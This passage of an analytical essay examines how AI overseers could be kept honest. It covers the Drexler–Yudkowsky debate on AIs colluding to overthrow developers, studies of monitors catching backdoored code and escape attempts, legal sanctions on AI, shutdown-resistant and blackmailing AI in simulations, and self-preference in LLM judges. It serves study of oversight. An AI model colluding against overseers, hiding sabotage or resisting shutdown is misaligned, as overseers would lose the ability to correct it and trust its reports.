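Drexler posted the argument on LessWrong in 2022. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that it takes some hubris to expect 20 entities much smarter than people to inform on each other if they could all do better by cooperating. They might not even need to communicate, since each could estimate how the others think and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same.

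Other commenters argued over whether AIs with different goals would have anything to gain. Suppose two AIs can either overthrow their developers together and toss a coin for control, or fail to cooperate and both be switched off. Let control be worth 1 to the winner and being switched off be worth 0. If their goals are exact opposites, losing is worth −1, and the coin toss has an expected value of

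½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0,

which is no better than being switched off. If the goals merely differ, losing is worth about 0, the coin toss is worth ½, and they should cooperate. Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with precisely opposed goals might inform on each other, but he thought that building such a pair would take far more control over AI goals than developers have.

This calculation explains why AIs might want to collude, and Drexler's conditions are meant to prevent them from succeeding. He argued that a system clever enough to infer that other AIs exist would also infer that some of them differ from it and work as critics or auditors, and would conclude that deception was risky. He asked for "something like a theorem" before anyone dismissed a promising approach. Yudkowsky answered that there would be no formal proof. He wrote that there is surely some possible set of 20 superintelligences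 in which one would defect, but developers can choose only from the minds that current training methods produce.

Yudkowsky then narrowed the dispute by saying he could well believe that developers might keep relatively weak general AIs from cooperating. He asked how anyone would use those weak systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler agreed that this was the key question. He proposed using AIs for bounded work in engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks, and to help build physical defences before dangerous systems appeared. He argued that the defenders would move first and could gather far more resources than a later attacker.

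Yudkowsky preferred a different gamble, though he expected it to fail too. He would build one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to think about minds. AIs that watch each other for lies have to think constantly about minds, deception and adversaries, the subjects he would most like a dangerous system to know nothing about. This objection applies to any AI overseer.

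Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what non-colluding AIs could accomplish, and how quickly. Drexler does not accept that they must be weak, and says his argument puts no limit on their intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks AIs capable enough to protect the world would also be capable enough to cooperate against it. His concession still matters for the chains that developers build now, because it allows that such chains could work when the systems they oversee are well short of superintelligence.

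### Positions in between

Another participant in these discussions found Drexler convincing about large, carefully built ensembles, but sided with Yudkowsky about two-player games. He expected the probability of collusion in an unconstrained debate to approach 1 as the players become more superintelligent. Drexler's conditions suggest why, since a debate has only two actors, often copies of the same model, that exchange several rounds of messages both can read. If they agree to mislead the judge, there is no third system to object.

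The same participant also liked algorithms in which an AI affects speed but not correctness. One example is branch and bound, which searches for the best solution and discards any group of options that it can prove contains nothing better. An AI can suggest where to look or propose a proof, but ordinary software checks the proof, so a bad suggestion wastes time without producing a wrong answer. The checker is one of the few overseers in an AI chain that work like Hurwicz's tyre spikes, though it works only on problems that people can state mathematically.

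Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, treated oversight between AIs as one of several partial safeguards. His 2022 essay *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, which drew heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman, surveys the strategies available if AI that transforms society arrived in a world otherwise much like the present one. His later essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes "AI checks and balances", in which some AIs criticise, supervise and even rewrite others, so that no single system would have to be safe on its own.

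He compares people to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child can't judge the candidates' business plans, but the candidates might criticise each other until the child only has to check basic facts. This works only if their disagreements come down to facts a child can check, and if at least one candidate would rather have the job than a share of what they could all take from the child together.

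*Response to Holden's alignment plan* objects that Karnofsky's tools are too similar to those people have already used to build institutions, few of which have reduced the risk of human extinction. This objection is fair against checks and balances alone, but weaker against a chain whose builders also rerun cases and erase the AIs' memories, which no institution has been able to try on its staff.

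### Putting numbers on a chain

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often a chain would fail, which a developer can't learn from arguments about what AIs could do. They modelled oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually stronger adversary called Houdini.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard has rating G and Houdini has rating H, the Guard wins with probability

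p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as Houdini wins 50 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. Each model received two ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once more intelligence no longer helps. Results from a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

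They then had up to 14 models play four games that resemble oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. Both sides improved with general ability, and the villagers, who were the Guards, improved faster.
- In Debate, the judge is the Guard, and the debaters argue for three rounds. On most of the question sets, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at winning the judge over.
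- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code. General ability helped Houdini much more than the Guard. The stronger models didn't hide their faults better. They more often managed to produce a fault that worked.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to contain it, and a third model narrates and decides who won. Stronger monitors did better, and stronger escapers did not.

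A developer can also link such games into a chain, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted Guard for the next step, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Let g be the gap in general Elo between the first Guard and the target, and d the gap between their ratings in the game. In the simplest case, where one point of general Elo adds one point to both game ratings, a chain of n equal steps succeeds with probability

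P(n) = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n).

Here d − g is Houdini's lead over a Guard of the same general ability, and g/n is the extra lead from being one step smarter. Engels and colleagues give the example of g = 500 and d = 300. Houdini's lead at equal ability is then −200, so the game favours the Guard. With a single step, Houdini leads by 300 points and oversight succeeds 15 percent of the time. With two steps, Houdini leads by 50 points at each, each step succeeds 43 percent of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 18 percent of the time. With three steps, the Guard has a 55 percent chance of winning each one but must win all three, so the chain's success rate falls to 16 percent. With ten steps, it is about 3 percent.

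Two steps are therefore best here. Each added step makes the individual contests easier but adds another contest that a Guard could lose. A Guard with a 200-point advantage wins each contest at most 76 percent of the time, however small the steps are, so a long enough chain will almost certainly fail.

There is no general formula for the best number of steps, n, so Engels and colleagues tried every value from 1 to 20. They found formulas for extreme cases. When Houdini almost always loses, the chain's chance of failure is roughly n times the small chance at each step, and this is lowest at n = g × ln(10)/400, where g is the gap in points. A gap of 1,500 points gives 8.6, so nine steps in practice. When the game is very hard for the Guard, or when neither side has an advantage at equal ability, a single step is best. A chain of this kind can only add to an advantage that overseers already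 have.

For a general gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated these rates of success:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. All four rates fall further against stronger targets. They are also extrapolations, since the models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377 in general Elo and no two were more than 274 points apart. The games are crude, and many of the planted faults would have been obvious to a person.

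The assumption about honesty matters more than any of this. The calculation treats a model that has passed oversight as a fully trustworthy Guard at the next step. Yet a Guard wins Backdoor Code by catching the other model sabotaging, and the calculation includes no step that makes the caught model honest. In the two-step example, if the promoted Guard is still disloyal more than about 18 percent of the time, and always lets the target through when it is, the chain does worse than a single step with the original Guard. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the steps fail independently and that debaters really oppose each other, and they created deception by instructing models to deceive. They acknowledged these limits and did not study collusion between debaters.

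A chain that runs for years also has to keep succeeding. If each use carries a 1 percent chance of permanent loss of control, and a developer uses the chain once a month, the chance of still having control falls to half in under six years. Engels and colleagues contrast such risks with US aircraft rules, which call for fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. Their own estimates fall far short of that standard, but developers can at least learn from them what to measure.

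### Critiques of critiques

The calculation for chains treats the difficulty of each game as fixed, but checking might become easier higher up the chain. Reading a long mathematical proof is hard, but judging someone's criticism of it may be easier, because the criticism points to the step in question. Judging a criticism of that criticism may be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with people and AI models in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*.

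The first experiment used 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 in each of five subjects. Some participants answered the questions. Others read two answers, with the reasoning behind them, and wrote a critique that ended in their own answer. At the next level, participants read two critiques and the original answers, then judged again. In high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent for first answers to 83 percent for critiques and 91 percent for critiques of critiques. A further level reached 94 percent. At higher levels, participants were generally more confident and, in most subjects, took less time.

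Each level uses more labour than the one before, so Wen and colleagues compared each one with a majority vote that took similar effort. A critique of critiques draws on about five pieces of work, and in mathematics it beat a vote among five first answers by 9 percentage points. Its advantage over a vote among ordinary critiques was much smaller, and in three of the five subjects it was less than one question out of 64. Most of the benefit came from the ordinary critiques.

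People then judged the work of AI models on questions too hard for most of them. On the harder mathematics questions, participants working alone scored 44 percent, and a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 63 percent. People reached 69 percent when they critiqued the model's answers and 70 percent when they judged the model's critiques of its own answers. This supports the amplified overseer, since people who were worse than the model at the task still improved on its answers. But adding a third level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and model. Wen and colleagues had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. An overseer would most need help with the questions the model always gets wrong, because all the answers and critiques the overseer receives may contain the same error.

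The results were weaker when AI models replaced the people. Wen and colleagues found that higher-level critiques brought little or no improvement over first answers in most cases. They also tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model more closely on questions it often got wrong. Its critique was right 98 percent of the time when both answers it was given were correct, but 56 percent of the time when only one was, which is not much better than chance. When both were wrong, it found the right answer only 1 percent of the time, and two further levels of critique made no real difference. The model mostly endorsed whatever the two answers agreed on.

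These models were small by the standards of 2026, and stronger ones may be better critics. Everyone who wrote an answer or a critique in the experiments was trying to get it right, so the results show how well layers of criticism correct honest mistakes, but not how well they work when a critic lies.

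## Legal sanction: what punishment does for human overseers and whether it can reach an AI

A corrupt auditor can lose her licence, and a corrupt police officer can go to prison. Economists treat the effect of such threats as a comparison between what an overseer gains by cheating and what she expects to lose by it. Let g be the gain, p the chance that someone detects and punishes the cheating, F the size of the penalty, and w the weight the overseer puts on it. Punishment deters her if

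p × F × w > g.

This is Hurwicz's requirement that illegal strategies be less attractive than legal ones, applied to a single temptation.

Suppose an inspector would gain 10 by passing a bad set of accounts and faces a 0.1 chance of a penalty of 200. If she counts the penalty in full (w = 1), the expected loss of 20 exceeds her gain, and she stays honest. If she gives it a quarter of its weight (w = 0.25), the expected loss falls to 5, and she cheats. People discount penalties for ordinary reasons, such as a trial that may be years away or a lack of money to pay a fine. At w = 0.25, a regulator could still deter her by raising the penalty above 400 or the chance of punishment above 0.2. At w = 0, no penalty would be large enough. Much of the dispute about punishing AI overseers is about whether w can be above 0 for them, and what else would change if it were.

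### Human overseers with something to lose

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the Chicago economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a way to give enforcers something to lose. A new enforcer gives her employer a sum of money as a bond. The employer pays her the interest on top of her salary, returns the bond as a pension when she retires, and keeps it if she is fired for corruption. In the example above, with w = 1, the bond has to exceed 100, because a 0.1 chance of losing 100 only offsets a gain of 10. At 5 percent interest, the bond would add about 5 a year to her ordinary wage.

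Few recruits could put up such a sum, but an employer can get a similar effect by paying more than other employers and making the pension forfeitable. The scheme weakens if those being overseen can outbid the employer. Brian Sweet's pay more than doubled when he left the PCAOB for KPMG, so losing an inspector's salary can't have worried him much.

Evidence on overseers themselves comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year field experiment with a different system. For some of the plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams re-check some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors had systematically reported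 emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution.

The last result matters most for meta-oversight because it shows that checking the checkers can also affect those they oversee. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't isolate the effect of the re-checks. It changed how the auditors earned their money and didn't threaten them with prison, so it is closer to Becker and Stigler's scheme than to criminal law.

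The other experiment tested the chance of detection more directly. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken counted the difference between their estimates and the villages' official accounts as missing money. In about half the villages, the teams building the roads knew in advance that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4 percent to 100 percent. Missing money fell from 27.7 percent of spending to 19.2 percent, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials. Many people considered the auditors' agency corrupt, so overseers can deter corruption even when they are not fully trusted.

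Audits became 25 times as likely, but missing money fell by only a little under a third. An audit raises p only if it finds the theft and somebody acts on the finding, so punishment is far from certain even when an audit is guaranteed. Some of the missing money may also have been waste that no threat would prevent.

Olken also had villages invite more residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This made little difference on average. *Monitoring Corruption* reports that it reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials. A likely reason is that villagers notice when their own pay is short but have less reason to check how much cement was delivered.

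### Penalties presuppose someone who minds them

Courts cannot currently fine or imprison an AI system. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that the law treats AI as property, which has no rights or duties and so can't be directly liable. Serious crimes also usually require a guilty mind, and the law doesn't recognise AI as having one. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) discusses the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to murder the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise". The judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason Chail went ahead, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook thinks a person who had sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

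Legislatures could change the law, but the penalties might still have no effect on an AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how the law deals with people who misbehave while acting on behalf of others. The person they act for can end the relationship, and they may also face fines, prison, the loss of a licence or damage to their reputation. These threats deter people because people want income, freedom and the good opinion of others. An AI agent doesn't value any of these by default, so the threats may barely deter it. Even ending the relationship may be difficult if the agent runs something important or can resist a shutdown.

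Developers might respond by building AIs that do want such things. Kolt thinks this could make matters worse. An AI that values its own money has a conflict of interest whenever it handles someone else's, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. If a fine can hurt an AI overseer, a bribe can also tempt it. An AI that values its freedom has a reason to resist being switched off, and switching it off is one of the main ways to stop it from doing harm.

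Kolt also argues that punishment often addresses the wrong problem. Unlike a chief executive who knowingly enriches himself at the shareholders' expense, a customer-service AI that misstates its company's refund policy may simply have met a question that differed from those in its training. The deterrence condition doesn't account for ability, and a monitor that can't recognise a hidden flaw in a program will miss it whatever the penalty.

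This last argument is a weaker case against legal sanctions in general than it looks. Fines can improve competence if they fall on somebody who can pay for improvements, such as a developer who can test the monitor more thoroughly. Also, not all AI failures are innocent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites simulations in which AI systems with conflicting goals attempted blackmail or leaked confidential information. When an AI's motives are at fault, it again matters whether a penalty could reach the AI.

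### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues believe that legal punishment could deter an AI. Kolt's argument is about AIs that don't want money or freedom for their own sake, but an AI may still need them for something else. A capable agent will need resources, above all computing power, whatever its goal. If it would lose those resources by breaking the law, it has a reason to obey, even if it feels no fear and has no respect for law. Arbel and colleagues make no claim about consciousness. They assume only that AIs pursue goals and adjust their behavior when its consequences change.

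They also argue that punishing only people would not be enough. If an employee of a supermarket chain commits a murder at work, the law may hold the company liable, but it also needs to be able to punish the employee, who knew what he was planning and could easily have stopped. AI agents make many decisions that no human reviews, so their owners are often in the same position as the company.

The main obstacle is working out which AI to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, the problem is worse, because Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can take it. The penalty has to fall on whatever shares the goal, which for AIs could be one conversation,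 all the copies of a model or a temporary team of several models.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate. Its AI manager could delegate limited authority through these certificates, for example by allowing one copy to read emails and another to spend up to $100. A public registry would let anyone dealing with an agent check its authority and, if necessary, let investigators trace the owner.

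Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp's internal incentives to solve the problem of the twins. A manager that gives broad powers to an AI with different goals may lose the company's assets, so it has reason to test and audit its subordinates. A-corps that do this badly run out of money and close, and those that survive act more or less as single agents that a fine can influence. Arbel and colleagues would make registration compulsory for AIs that take significant actions in public. They would not rely on businesses adopting the scheme voluntarily, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer prefers not to know who is on the other side.

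Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would be most useful to criminals. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents seeking resources would otherwise get them in less visible ways, whereas courts can confiscate an A-corp's assets and close it. They also address the worry that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They argue that obeying the law would benefit it more than it does now, and that other A-corps that profit from the legal order would help defend it. But this works only as long as the law is stronger than the A-corps, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's sociopaths had reasons to keep the peace only until they could take the treasure.

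Punishment is also limited because an A-corp can lose no more than it owns. If cheating gains 10 and carries a 0.1 chance of punishment, an A-corp that owns 50 expects to lose at most 5, so it cheats. To be deterred, it would need assets above 100, which would serve as Becker and Stigler's bond. The bond would have to be far larger for an overseer whose failure could do damage worth billions.

The biggest difficulty for an oversight chain is the conflict between A-corps and the safeguards against collusion. Drexler wants AI critics that judge one problem, remember nothing and have no future in which to collect a reward, which means they also couldn't be made to pay a fine. The law can influence an A-corp only if it has lasting goals and assets, but these also enable it to keep a bargain with another AI. A developer may be able to make an AI overseer easy to deter or hard to corrupt, but doing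 both would require combining the two designs in a way that neither Drexler nor Arbel and colleagues have worked out.

### A fund on the Roman model

A smaller step would be to set money aside without giving the AI assets of its own. Roman law did something similar with slaves. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) recounts that slaves could not at first be sued, which caused trouble for owners who wanted to leave business to them. Roman lawyers developed the use of the peculium, a fund that a slave managed for the owner. The owner was fully liable for deals the slave made on the owner's direct orders, but for deals the slave made in the course of managing the fund, creditors could recover only up to the fund's value.

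Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest a "digital peculium", under which AI agents would need either registered capital, held in something like an escrow account, or insurance to cover the damage they might do. They compare this with maritime law, which treats a ship as a defendant because the ship is in port and its owner is elsewhere. If the owner ignores a claim, a court can seize and sell the ship.

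Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, accepts that legal systems could create such structures today, but thinks that long-abandoned laws associated with slavery are a poor argument for doing so. The proposal doesn't depend on the Roman precedent, since escrow and compulsory insurance are already used for other reasons. The cap on liability is a more practical problem. If an AI auditor has a fund of $1 million and misses a fraud of $50 million, the victims bear most of the loss, and an owner who can lose only the fund has less reason to be careful. Insurance would reduce the victims' losses, and premiums that rise with bad results would give the owner more reason to be careful.

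A fund also does more to compensate than to deter, because the money belongs to the owner and the AI may not care about losing it. An AI that did care might still escape the sanction. Leibo and colleagues warn that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the directors of a failed company sometimes start another to avoid its debts. People find this harder because they have only one body and can't easily replace the people who know them. Leibo and colleagues propose that registrars record which AI created which, and that the companies running the underlying models refuse service to sanctioned agents.

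In one version of their scheme, penalties would apply to the AI overseers themselves. If an agent causes harm, the agents supervising it would lose some of their capacity or be monitored more closely, and its colleagues might go on probation for failing to watch it. If supervisors mind the penalty, this gives them a reason to look harder, but also a reason to hide what they find, since a failure that nobody reports brings no penalty. Human organisations have the same problem when they punish managers for misconduct that those managers uncover.

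### Obeying the law without fear of it

If punishing an AI is difficult, developers could try to make punishment unnecessary. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey human laws. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a wider programme called legal alignment, in which AI systems would follow legal rules, principles and methods. Such an agent would obey the law by design, even when it had no chance of being punished.

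The idea is attractive for overseers because it would not require them to own or fear anything. But the law is hard to apply to an AI. Kolt imagines a founder who leaves three AI agents to build a company. One collects data from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms, another takes ideas from patent databases, and the third writes a glowing sales forecast for investors. Whether the forecast is fraud would normally depend on what its writer knew and intended, and the law has no settled way to apply those words to a model. Kolt adds that legislators wrote existing law without such actors in mind, and that AI agents may eventually help write the rules that govern them.

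An overseer may also obey the law and still do the job poorly. It is illegal for an inspector to take bribes or falsify a report, but the law regulates much less how carefully she inspects. An AI monitor could approve everything without breaking any law. Someone would also have to check that the model had really learned to obey the law, and that check would rely on the tests and monitors that developers already use.

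Software could instead check each action before it happens. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose listing each AI agent on a public register that ties it to a responsible person or company. Contracts and policies would be written in both ordinary language and code. Before an agent acts, a component called the legal interlock would run the code and allow the action, block it or refer it elsewhere for a decision.

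Their example is a payment between two AI agents, one working for a bank and the other for its corporate customer. At present, the agents' access keys prove that they may connect to each other's systems, but the limits on how much each may pay or request are in paper documents and separate databases, which neither agent can read in time. The interlock would block a payment above the limit, whatever led the agent to attempt it. Like Hurwicz's tyre spikes, it prevents the act, so it doesn't matter whether the agent cares about the consequences.

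Blycha and colleagues designed this system and list its empirical validation as an open question. The system depends on someone writing good rules in advance, and it can't bind agents outside it. Ordinary code can handle simple clauses, such as a spending limit, but others need software that interprets language. That software may make mistakes, so it needs an overseer too. Blycha and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the part that learns from experience tighten the limits but requiring a person's approval to loosen them.

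The interlock is less useful for controlling overseers than for controlling the agents they watch. A program can block a dishonest payment, but an overseer's typical offence is to say nothing. When a monitor reads a suspicious file and raises no alarm, the program has no act to block. The rules could require a certificate of inspection before anything proceeds, but a lazy or dishonest monitor can issue certificates as easily as it can keep quiet.

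### Retraining and shutdown

Developers can retrain a failed monitor or shut it down without a court order. Leibo and colleagues list several functions of sanctions, including deterring others, satisfying people's need for justice, taking a faulty system out of use and correcting its behaviour. Retraining and shutdown serve the last two. They deter only if the prospect of them improves the monitor's behaviour beforehand.

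Retraining mostly works by correction. A developer who penalises a monitor in training for approving sabotaged code changes the numbers inside the model, and the changed model may then catch such code without expecting any penalty. Arbel and colleagues point out that the model may learn a different lesson from the one intended. They compare it to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is allowed.

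Blycha and colleagues write that a legal penalty imposed after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on an AI agent's next act. Developers don't currently retrain models systematically on the legal consequences of what those models did in use, so fining an agent's owner doesn't change the agent. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether agents would adjust if the consequences did reach them, and suggest using records from their system to find out.

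An AI that did foresee retraining or shutdown would be easier to deter, but it could choose between behaving well and lowering p by hiding what it did. Cynthia Holder and Sweet faced the same choice when the KPMG scheme came to light, and they destroyed evidence. Arbel and colleagues describe AIs that try to preserve their goals or avoid being switched off. An AI overseer with these tendencies would have a w above 0, which its developers would have good reason not to want.

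The problem of the twins also applies to shutdown. If every copy of a model shares the same goal, ending one conversation barely sets that goal back. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown are a safety risk. This deliberately makes F smaller in the deterrence condition, giving up some of the threat so that the models have less reason to resist it. Arbel and colleagues note that the promise will help only if the model's goals attach to its weights.

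Correction has an advantage over punishment because retraining a model can change every copy that the developer runs. Sacking one corrupt inspector may make her colleagues more afraid, but otherwise leaves them as they were. If retraining reliably removed the fault, an AI overseer would need no legal sanction, though someone would still have to notice the fault first.

### When the penalty falls on the human reviewer

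The amplified overseer seems to avoid these difficulties, because courts and employers can still punish her. The threat of punishment can keep her from taking bribes or approving work she knows to be bad, but it may be unable to make her check properly.

A version of the deterrence condition shows why. Let c be the cost of a careful check, in time and effort, and let the check lower the chance that she faces a penalty for missing a fault from p₀ to p₁. It is worth her while if

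(p₀ − p₁) × F × w > c.

With a penalty of 200 and a weight of 1, a check that lowers the chance from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces the overseer's expected penalty by 16, so she will put in a good deal of effort. If she can't follow the AI's analysis, and the most careful check lowers the chance only to 0.099, the reduction is 0.2. Doubling the penalty raises the reduction to 0.4. She may then do better to approve everything and keep tidy records, to reject anything unusual, or to find another job.

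Her position is likely to be common. Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a basic contradiction in asking humans to monitor systems built to outperform them. The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight in some settings. Blycha and colleagues compare the person responsible for an AI agent to a parent, who can answer for a child because the parent can keep up with what the child does. Nobody can keep up with an agent that acts in many places at once at machine speed.

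The people above her may escape as well. Leibo and colleagues expect owners to argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw the particular decision. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, in which nobody answers for a harm. He would close it partly with strict liability, which makes someone liable without proof of fault. Users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for harm to the public.

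Existing law may already make companies liable for some of the harm their AI agents cause. Blycha and colleagues argue that unpredictability is a poor excuse once everyone knows that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, because liability depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not on exactly how it came about. They cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They are more cautious than Krook about strict liability, and warn that companies that cannot manage or insure the risk might stop using AI agents. That might be the right outcome where nobody can check what the agents do.

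Penalties do the most good when they fall on whoever can change the system. An employer can choose a better monitor or cut a reviewer's caseload, and the developer can change the monitor, but the reviewer can do none of these things. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the July intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If the state wins, the penalty will fall on the company that decided how to monitor the agents.

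## Motives and independence: why human overseers break ranks and whether AI overseers do

A penalty deters an overseer only if somebody might catch her. When nobody can, p in the deterrence condition is 0, and any gain should make her cheat. Many people stay honest anyway, and human oversight relies on them because nobody can re-check every audit or inspection.

### Honesty without punishment

To measure this kind of honesty, researchers ask participants to toss a coin or roll a die in private and report the result, with some results paying more than others. Researchers can't prove that a particular participant lied, but they can compare a whole group's reports with the odds. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they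 could have gained by lying. If a coin toss paid only for heads, that would mean about 62 percent of people claiming heads, compared with 50 percent if everyone were honest and 100 percent if everyone who got tails lied.

Abeler and colleagues then compared many possible explanations and ran new experiments to choose between them. The results suggested that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The wish to look honest depends on the audience. An inspector whose closest audience is the firm she inspects may care more about seeming reasonable than strict. Honesty also varies with the person and the situation. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* reports that a synthesis of 565 studies linked dishonesty to both age and gender.

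*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used parking tickets in Manhattan to study, outside the laboratory, how officials from 149 countries behaved when they faced the same rules and no punishment. Until late 2002, the police could ticket the cars of United Nations diplomats, but diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make the diplomats pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million.

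Diplomats could leave parking tickets unpaid without punishment, but how often they did so varied widely by country. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, while those from the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had none. Fisman and Miguel compared the tickets with a survey-based index of corruption in each diplomat's home country. After they adjusted for the size of each mission, coming from a country as clean as Norway was associated with about 80 percent fewer violations than coming from one as corrupt as Nigeria. But home norms explain only part of the pattern. The raw correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was just 0.18, and Kuwait did not rank as particularly corrupt.

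In October 2002, the city gained the power to take diplomatic plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Violations fell by about 98 percent. In this setting, enforcement had a bigger effect than differences in norms between countries.

Diplomats also collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was fastest among those from countries with little corruption, who had few tickets to begin with. Fisman and Miguel think these diplomats were partly adapting to a place where nobody enforced the rules. For overseers, this suggests that conscience can replace punishment for a while but weakens if people see that breaking the rules has no consequences.

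### Loyalty to colleagues

The same wish for approval can make an overseer protect the people she works with. By Brian Sweet's account, his friend Cynthia Holder consulted him about a possible flaw in a KPMG audit while she was still a PCAOB inspector. Career interest often favours leniency too. In Gujarat, auditors reported false pollution readings as long as the plants they audited chose and paid them.

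Research on whistleblowers shows how much help people need before they will report their own side. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowing cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that whistleblower programmes work better if they pay rewards, protect people from retaliation, accept anonymous reports, give advice and have enough staff and money. All 30 cases involve people who came forward, so they can't show directly what kept others quiet.

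*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other influences on the decision to report. People are more likely to report wrongdoing if it is serious, if they expect the organisation to act on a report, and if they want to get the organisation back on track. Money matters most when the misconduct seems minor and conscience alone doesn't move them to report it. Some of these motives are forms of loyalty. A person who cares about her firm may hide its failings or report them, depending partly on whether she thinks reporting will help. This may be one reason Hurwicz found intervenors so rare.

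An AI overseer has no pension or future employer to worry about, but it could still side with the system it oversees. Even an impartial AI overseer could make the same mistakes as that system. A developer can prevent favouritism by hiding whose work the overseer is judging, but shared mistakes need a different remedy.

### Models that prefer their own answers

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as the tendency of a language model acting as a judge to favour its own outputs over those of other models. It is harder to measure than it sounds, because a model that writes the best answers ought to rank its own answers highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test of models that judge medical answers, deals with this by holding the answer fixed. For each answer, the measure is

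D = average rank from outside judges − rank from the answer's own model,

where 1 is the best rank. If outside judges place an answer third on average and its own model places it first, D is 2. A mediocre answer that outsiders rank fifth and its own model ranks fourth also shows self-preference, with D = 1.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested for the bias, all of which handle both images and text. The strength varied widely, from relatively little in GPT-4o to one of the stronger biases in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some judges also favoured models from their own family. Among models based on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores that one model gave another were higher than expected. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since 12 tosses of a fair coin produce nine or more heads about 7 percent of the time. If the pattern is real, a developer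 who replaces a biased judge with another model from the same family may keep much of the bias.

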